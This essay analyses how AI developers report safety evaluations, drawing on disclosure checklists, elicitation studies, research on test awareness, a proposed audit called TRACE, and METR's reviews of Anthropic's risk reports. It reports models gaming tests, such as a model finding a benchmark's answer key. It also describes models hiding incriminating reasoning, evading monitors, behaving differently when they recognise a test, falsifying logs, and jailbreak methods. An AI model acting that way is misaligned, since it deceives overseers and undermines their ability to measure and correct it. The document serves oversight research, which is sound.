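Scores for individual tests were lower than that combined score. OpenAI met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The counts weight all criteria equally, so omitting the number of questions lowers a score as much as omitting why the test matters.

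No company published a sample question or a full account of elicitation. Stein-Perlman had asked for concrete conditions that would have falsified a company's conclusion, but no company gave any.

The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They disclose that their comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had to find every correct option while Gemini had only to pick one.

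Because of the same difference in format, an improvement in o3 didn't show in OpenAI's results. OpenAI used the easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that progress in virology had stopped. OpenAI said which version it had used but not how that choice might affect the scores, though SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

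Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the test required recall or planning, or how precise an answer had to be.

The companies already had some of the missing information. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its own use. Anthropic published a threshold for many individual tests but did not say what combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion.

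Three reports from one spring can't show how the industry reports now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Their finding about falsification is still the most telling, because it concerns a disclosure that takes only a sentence and the companies were the most careful of the time.

### Who tested, and with what settings?

STREAM covers little about the testers themselves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and by outside organisations, on how fully each covered nine matters. A report scored 0 on a matter if it disclosed nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for the reports' own limitations (1.30) and for what the testers were evaluating (1.25). They were lowest for the testers' access to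 the model and other resources (0.35) and for the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes who chose the testers, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had.

Only 7 of the 20 reports disclosed what access or resources the testers had. Only 3 gave any information about integrity, and these tended to describe the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison, not those of the testers. None specified when its findings would expire, for instance after a certain amount of further training.

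The scores measure only thoroughness, so a report that openly explained why it had no outside review would get full marks for review. Reporting rules were no better on the weakest points. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, 8 called for disclosure about integrity and 2 about access.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database for tracing published scores back to the test runs behind them. It contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", a reader can find the version of the test, the subset of questions and the scoring rule used.

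For 96.5% of the measurements, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The missing setting was usually the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary between attempts, or the limit on the length of those answers. For tests of agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues look for.

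On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of this gap may arise because part of the data came from leaderboards and automatic conversion, which can miss a setting that a developer mentions in the appendix to a long PDF. But a reader who has to search appendices for a setting isn't much better off than if the developer had left it out.

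Independent checks were rare, with 98.2% of the combinations reported by only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% that Ghosh and colleagues allow. Because the settings are missing, nobody can tell whether these disagreements come from different models, different settings or mistakes.

Even a complete entry in this database would leave out the warrant, which is the reason a result supports a safety conclusion. Someone who knows every setting behind o3's virology score can repeat the test but doesn't know why 59% was acceptable.

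### What can developers reasonably leave out?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. The paper is part of a series by members of an international network of government institutes.

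Many reports disclose less about a test's purpose than the Canadians advise. A test might represent an ordinary user who asks once, or a criminal who rephrases the same request hundreds of times, and a good result in the first setting is weak evidence about the second. The Canadians refer readers to companion posts by the French institute, INESIA, on the decision a test should inform, by the EU AI Office on the choice of risks, and by Singapore's institute on complex systems. Their own minimum list doesn't include the result that would have changed the conclusion, perhaps because the list is meant for evaluators, who often have no say in the decision.

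ISED favors transparency by default but lists three things to withhold: dangerous material in the test questions, attack methods that would help criminals, and questions that could end up in later models' training data. Evaluators can still describe how they built and validated a hidden set of questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. How much they disclose should depend on whether the reader is the public, a trusted body such as a government institute, or the developer that has to fix the problem.

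Developers have other good reasons to be brief. McCaslin and colleagues note that many teams, some of them outside the company, run and review these tests under intense time pressure before a commercial launch. Reed and colleagues write that prompting techniques may be commercially valuable as well as useful to attackers. Thorough reporting also takes time away from testing, and Staufer and colleagues think this would affect small organisations most. One expert they interviewed said that some report writers believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

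Longer reports aren't necessarily more useful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's cards are usually shorter, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found one of them "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that policymakers have little time and read such reports at a high level. A short report that explained its main inference would therefore serve them better than a long one in which the inference was hard to find.

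These reasons justify some omissions much better than others. If a question about a pathogen is dangerous, a developer can black out the pathogen's name, and publishing a single question will hardly spoil a benchmark. A developer can also show its elicitation methods to an independent body that vouches for them, instead of publishing them. None of these reasons explains why a company would not disclose what result would have worried it.

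The best defence for not stating a pass mark is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together, in a young science, and can't honestly reduce their judgement to one. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would have raised their estimate of the risk, which they could revise later. That seems a fair compromise. A company that can't name even one such set has given readers little reason to think that its tests could have affected the decision.

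### Following the argument in a system card

Khuu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the argument of the entire system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two of them marked every claim about the system's abilities or a threat that OpenAI had dealt with, and a third expert checked the results. They found 74 claims and worked back from these to 22 requirements that the card left implicit.

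The support for the 22 requirements was very uneven. Twenty-nine claims were about chemical and biological capabilities, while the requirement that GPT-5 be fair rested on one benchmark and no definition of fairness. Half of the evidence on chemical and biological capabilities concerned safeguards, so that part of the argument depends heavily on the safeguards working. Beyond safeguards, the evidence on chemistry was little more than one assessment against a threshold. The card also mentioned a campaign with 12 independent PhD-level experts, but gave no further details about them. Khuu and colleagues worded the requirements themselves, and OpenAI might not agree that it was trying to show all of them.

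Some conclusions in more recent cards depend on older cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). This is a better comparison than the one between Sonnet 4 and a model that might be dangerous. It is sound if Anthropic judged the older model correctly and the new one doesn't differ in any way that matters, so a reader has to check the older card as well.

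OpenAI could not compare GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, with a safer predecessor. The model's cyber capabilities went beyond those of any earlier OpenAI model. In August, OpenAI had said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds. OpenAI said a model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

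OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra reached this level. The card's opening overview describes the first condition more loosely, replacing "critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and omitting the severity levels. A model could fit that description and still fall short of the threshold. The overview gives no test scores for its conclusion, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports scores of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. To judge whether these scores show that Astra met the threshold, a reader needs to know how closely the benchmarks' targets resemble hardened critical systems and why 42.4% is enough.

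A mistake in that step would at least be a cautious one, since OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections. The claims that those protections work need more scrutiny, because they justify releasing a Critical model. One such claim is that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

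OpenAI discloses several steps of its argument that Astra resists attacks. It had other models write a fixed set of prompts designed to get harmful help with biology, violence and cybersecurity, then measured how often Astra refused and reported a margin of error. It turned off its other production safeguards, so the result measures the model alone. Half the prompts came from a model that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which is a reason to think Astra learned to resist more than the kinds of attack it was trained on.

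The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is biased towards Astra because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. A second test, in which attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, is less affected by this problem. OpenAI says these attackers differed considerably from those it used in training. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too. Together, the two tests are good evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessors.

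Whether Astra is hard enough to jailbreak is a separate question. In the second test, it succeeds only if it withstands every attempt the attacker can make. If it withstood 99% of attempts, and each attempt was independent, it would withstand a hundred in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). So the answer depends on how persistent real attackers are and how many of them the other safeguards stop. In its account of these two tests, OpenAI doesn't specify a refusal rate or number of attempts that Astra had to withstand. It does say that the additional safeguards make jailbreaks much more difficult, so readers need to check the evidence on those safeguards to judge whether Astra is robust enough, and not only more robust.

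In its overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. If the flags came from monitors that read this reasoning, Astra could have received fewer of them partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

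OpenAI kept revising the card after the release and listed the changes at the top, so readers who had relied on an earlier version could see what had been corrected. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly.

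## When does a test result show how a system will behave in use?

OpenAI cautioned about Astra that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same applies to any safety case built on tests. A test records what a model did, but a safety case has to establish what the model can do if somebody misuses it and what it will do when left to act on its own. Evaluators measure the first with capability evaluations and the second with propensity evaluations, and either kind can give misleading results.

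### Successes and failures

In a capability evaluation, success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that breaks into a practice network once is able to do so, however many other attempts failed. A failure shows inability only if the elicitation was good enough that a capable model would have succeeded. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

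Someone still has to read the transcript when a model succeeds. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model guessed on some questions which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. Its correct answers on those questions didn't demonstrate the research ability that the score was supposed to measure.

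Finding the upper limit of a model's ability takes a lot of human work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in when an obstacle unrelated to the capability, such as a CAPTCHA or a policy refusal, stops the model. Testers can do this for a few tasks but not for hundreds, so most benchmark scores come from models that nobody helped.

### How much elicitation changes a score

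In 2025, AI Lab Watch collected three comparisons that show how weak elicitation can be. The models are now obsolete, but the size of the differences is still informative.

Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and the earlier Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21. METR had already tested Sonnet 3.6 on the same part and got 0.51. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

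Meta elicited its model's capabilities so poorly on some cyber tests that the score on one set rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers reran it. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was true, but its tests gave no good reason to believe it.

Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The lower score fits a user who takes the first answer, and the higher score fits one who can try several times and keep the best result. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. If its attempts were independent, such a model would succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

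In a more systematic comparison, the UK AI Security Institute gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how long it can work. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

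| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

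The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. But the institute's cyber results support the same conclusion. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their failures at that limit can't show that they couldn't solve the remaining exercises.

Newer models made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that tests each release with the same modest budget may therefore miss much of the improvement, which is a flaw in a test meant to warn of danger.

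Some of the gain came from generous test rules. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback but 8.3 without it. The amount of feedback a test allows should depend on the threat. An attacker quickly learns whether a break-in worked, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not know for weeks whether the instructions were any good.

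Scores that stop rising as the budget grows are better evidence that a model can't do a task than a single low score is. They aren't conclusive, because the model might do better with different tools. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple and present the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

Elicitation also takes time, which outside testers often don't get. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit the time. The disclosure standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

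### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

More time and better tools won't help if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. It might behave well because it expects evaluators to be watching, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. A test can also make a model look less safe than it would be in use, because the model might misbehave when it recognises a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

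The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol stating that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can recognise a test without writing about it, so the lower figure may not mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's own system card cautioned against taking the drop as good news.

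Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this unstated recognition. One copy of the model translates the numbers inside the original model into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The explanations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions, such as deleting important files, in which Claude never mentioned being tested. In real conversations the figure was under 1%. Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

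What a model says about being tested may have little to do with internal signs that it has noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured both in six models whose inner workings researchers can inspect. A simple internal measure could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the two measures was always below 0.19. The internal difference doesn't prove that a model has concluded anything about being tested, but a low rate of stated awareness is poor evidence that it didn't notice.

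Researchers can also question a model to see whether it can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user had a genuine need for the answer. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

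Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check. The scores also depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, and every model judged those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most genuine.

These figures can't be ranked against one another. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness in research by Neo Research, a Singaporean laboratory. Without knowing what Neo Research counted, a reader can't tell whether that is worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's 16%.

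### Does recognition change behaviour?

In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, then tested them in scenarios such as one in which a model can falsify logs to avoid a penalty. The training reduced covert actions, but it also made the models reason more often about being tested. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they inserted it. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the models believing they were being tested.

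In a follow-up in March 2026, OpenAI traced where this reasoning came from. While o3 was still learning general skills, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test samples in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of that training used alignment scenarios, so a model can become test-aware without the developer doing anything to encourage it.

The follow-up also shows that a good result can be hard to interpret. Between the end of that stage and the public release of o3, the rate of misaligned actions in the log scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of samples with reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. o3 may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons, or it may only have stopped writing about the graders. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

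Other experiments have found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues that found adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high awareness rate is therefore a reason to check a result, but not enough by itself to reject it.

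Some evaluators could not resolve the doubt. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. METR (2026) saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

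Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the tested settings, but he thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### Which claims survive?

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which is used to assess how much of a particular safety claim still holds when there is evidence that the model behaves differently in tests. Its central measure is the evaluation differential, the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use.

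An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. If an evaluator samples equally from the two settings and reports only the average, both models score 50%. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare results between the settings, and running the benchmark more times doesn't help if only the average is reported.

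TRACE sorts claims into four classes.

| Class | When a claim belongs in it | What the developer may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | It says that the model can do something, or sets a limit that the difference doesn't threaten | The original claim, under the conditions tested or as a limit in one direction |
| Degraded | It gives a rate, and the rate differs between tests and use | A rough range or direction for the rate in use |
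| Inverted | It says that a rate stays within a limit, but the estimated rate in use breaks the limit | Only what happened in the test |
| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the difference | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence would settle it |

To illustrate an inverted claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes, or covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, in 5% of tests. Its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use, the rate there is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result seemed to support it. A real audit would have to establish the 20-point difference, which is invented in this example.

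To estimate how much a system's behavior in tests differs from its behavior in use, an auditor first writes down the exact claim and what behavior would contradict it. The auditor then builds versions of the test tasks that look like ordinary use, has independent people try to tell the two sets apart, and runs the same model on both. Removing possible signs of a test one at a time shows which ones affect the result.

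Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, considering the claim that, after training, the rate of scheming in use stays below an acceptable limit. The researchers measured the rate in standard tests and again with test-related reasoning suppressed, and the second rate was substantially higher. If ordinary use contains fewer hints of a test, the rate there may be closer to the higher figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a risk of inversion. They don't call the claim inverted, because OpenAI gave no limit to compare the rates with, and a test with some reasoning suppressed still isn't ordinary use. They would accept the claim that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, partly because the models were aware of being tested.

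TRACE is untested. Vishwarupe and colleagues worked only from companies' public accounts of past incidents and did not measure any differences themselves. They call a first audit with a frontier developer the most immediate priority. That audit's imitation of ordinary use would also be a test. If the model recognized it as one, it would behave as it had in the original test, and the auditor would find no difference even if there was a large one in real use. The independent raters are only a partial check, since a model may detect things that people don't. If the developer alone chooses what counts as ordinary use, it could also abuse that choice.

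### What a report has to disclose

To check a claim that a model can't do something, readers need the elicitation and scoring details listed in the STREAM checklist. They also need to know the token budget, how many attempts the model got at each task, what feedback it received and whether the score was still rising at the end of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets for this reason. A developer should also give the best score anyone else has achieved on the same test with this model or an earlier one, because a large gap, such as 0.24 against 0.51, would give readers reason to question the elicitation.

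For claims about how a model tends to behave, the report should say how the testers checked whether the model recognised it was being tested, and how often the same method found signs of this awareness in each test and in real use. Li and colleagues want awareness scores published beside benchmark results. The report should also say whether the model behaved differently when it showed these signs, and whether anyone reran the tasks in a more realistic form. If the testers couldn't see the model's reasoning or internal states, the report should say so, because finding no awareness is then only weak evidence that there was none.

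A developer that can't provide this should narrow its conclusion to what the tests showed. In the invented hacking example, "the model cannot get an amateur into a defended company network" would become "the model solved 4 of 40 practice networks, given five attempts at each and thirty commands per attempt". "The model does not sabotage its users' work" would become "we saw no sabotage in these tests, and we don't know how often the model recognised that it was being tested".

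The narrower claim may be too weak to support the decision that depended on the original. If the developer planned to justify releasing the model by claiming it couldn't help an amateur, the developer now needs another argument, such as evidence that the model's safeguards would stop the amateur. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the original and narrowed claims printed side by side, so that a developer can't quietly reword a claim until it passes. They add that readers would still have to notice that the new claim is weaker.

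## How can evidence the public does not see be checked?

When the evidence behind a safety conclusion has to stay private, a developer can show it to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public how well it supports the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025.

In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways sabotage might happen and made three general claims about the model, such as that it was unreliable at long and complex tasks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a critique by its own stress-testing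 team, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. METR agreed that the risk was low and explained where it found the argument weak. For readers who can't see the evidence, that explanation is more useful than the verdict alone.

### Three questions about each claim

METR judges every major claim in a risk report on adequacy of information, analytical rigor and agreement. Information is adequate if the developer explains its evidence clearly and leaves no ambiguity that it could easily clear up by sharing more. The analysis is rigorous if the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is as confident as the evidence warrants. METR agrees with a claim if it thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or elsewhere.

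"Adequacy of information" concerns how clearly the developer presents the evidence, not how strong the evidence is. In a 2026 review, METR had no complaint about Anthropic's information but still found that the evidence didn't establish the conclusion.

METR also grades the issues it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would make METR disagree with that conclusion.

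| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claims assessed | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the reasoning | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the information | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims METR agreed with in full | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Claims with a critical issue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

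The two 2026 columns describe METR's updated reviews, which take Anthropic's corrections into account. The counts don't reliably show whether the reports improved, because the claims differ in number and importance. But in 2026 METR objected mostly to the reasoning, which is also the weakest part of system cards.

One of the objections from 2025 shows such a gap. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Anthropic had also rated the complexity of the actions that some kinds of sabotage would require, without explaining how it arrived at the ratings. If the actions were simpler than Anthropic assumed, the model's trouble with complex tasks would give little assurance that it couldn't carry them out.

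METR asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical to its conclusion. A reviewer with limited time needs to know this to decide what to check most carefully.

Under METR's definitions, a reviewer who agrees with a report's main conclusion can't have found a critical issue, however bad the developer's argument for it. Readers therefore can't tell from the absence of critical issues whether the report supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues critical.

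### The assurance checklist

An outsider can't check some facts about a model without the developer's help. METR therefore wrote down ten assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one, with a short explanation. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. In simplified form, the assumptions included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its scores on dangerous capabilities.
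- METR knew about any surprising feature that would substantially change what the model could do.
- Nobody knew of a reason why the model's test results would be unusually misleading.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic had held back nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomy could be.

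Each item on the checklist addresses a possible defeater, such as an internal tool, unknown to METR, that made the model much better at programming. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the items are side-claims that the developer vouches for.

A specific answer is more useful than a general promise of cooperation because other people can contradict it. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. It also arranged interviews with employees who had not seen them, to check whether they would give the same account. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one person, which is very little evidence.

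The checklist did turn up one important error. METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure might teach a model to write what looks good. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest.

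METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or on the documents it depended on. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that the company had received no reports of noncompliance concerning sabotage. This is reassuring only if employees with concerns would have reported them under that policy.

The public can read the ten assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. METR confirms that Anthropic completed the checklist but doesn't say which assumptions it confirmed. METR also couldn't verify some of what it received, including Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) had grown from one model to the next. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that a determined developer could game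 the process.

### From one draft to the next

Anthropic revised its 2025 report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The drop understates how much changed, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

If a reviewer persuades a developer to fix mistakes in a risk report before publication, the public sees a better argument but may never learn how weak the original was. This matters because the developer may already have released the model based on the original argument.

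METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one that took account of the corrections. The later version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, lists every issue METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions: two significant, six minor and one that private correspondence had already partly settled. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated what abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a testable form. When METR (2026) published the next pair of reviews in May, it recommended that readers use the original review.

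METR dropped some of its objections for reasons the public can't examine. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted an analysis of the cause before treating this as evidence of anything. Anthropic explained the cause in private and METR withdrew the objection, but readers don't know what the explanation was.

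At other times METR passed on what it had learned. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had then done a basic human check of those environments, which removed much of METR's doubt. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught. The second reaction is just as reasonable as the first, because an error is equally good evidence of careless checking whether or not it favours the developer.

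### A survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Staff were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report, in a passage METR quotes, that none of the 16 participants believed it could.

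The system card for Opus 4.6, which METR also quotes, describes the first round of answers differently. It says that three people had answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

In its March review, METR said one of its two major disagreements with Anthropic was over the lack of convincing evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. (The other concerned the alignment tests, partly because of evaluation awareness.) METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. It also thought "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the survey's result, since going back to the five respondents might have pressured them to change their answers.

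The survey mattered even more to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which also covers the danger that models could automate research and development. METR examined the questionnaire in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found several problems.

The most basic problem was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

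The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that their answers would help to rule ASL-4, one of Anthropic's stricter safety levels, in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge these capabilities well, because its experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

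METR had no particular reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. But contacting only the five people with alarming answers was one-sided, even if the conversations themselves were fair. Some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. A follow-up with all sixteen could have moved answers in either direction.

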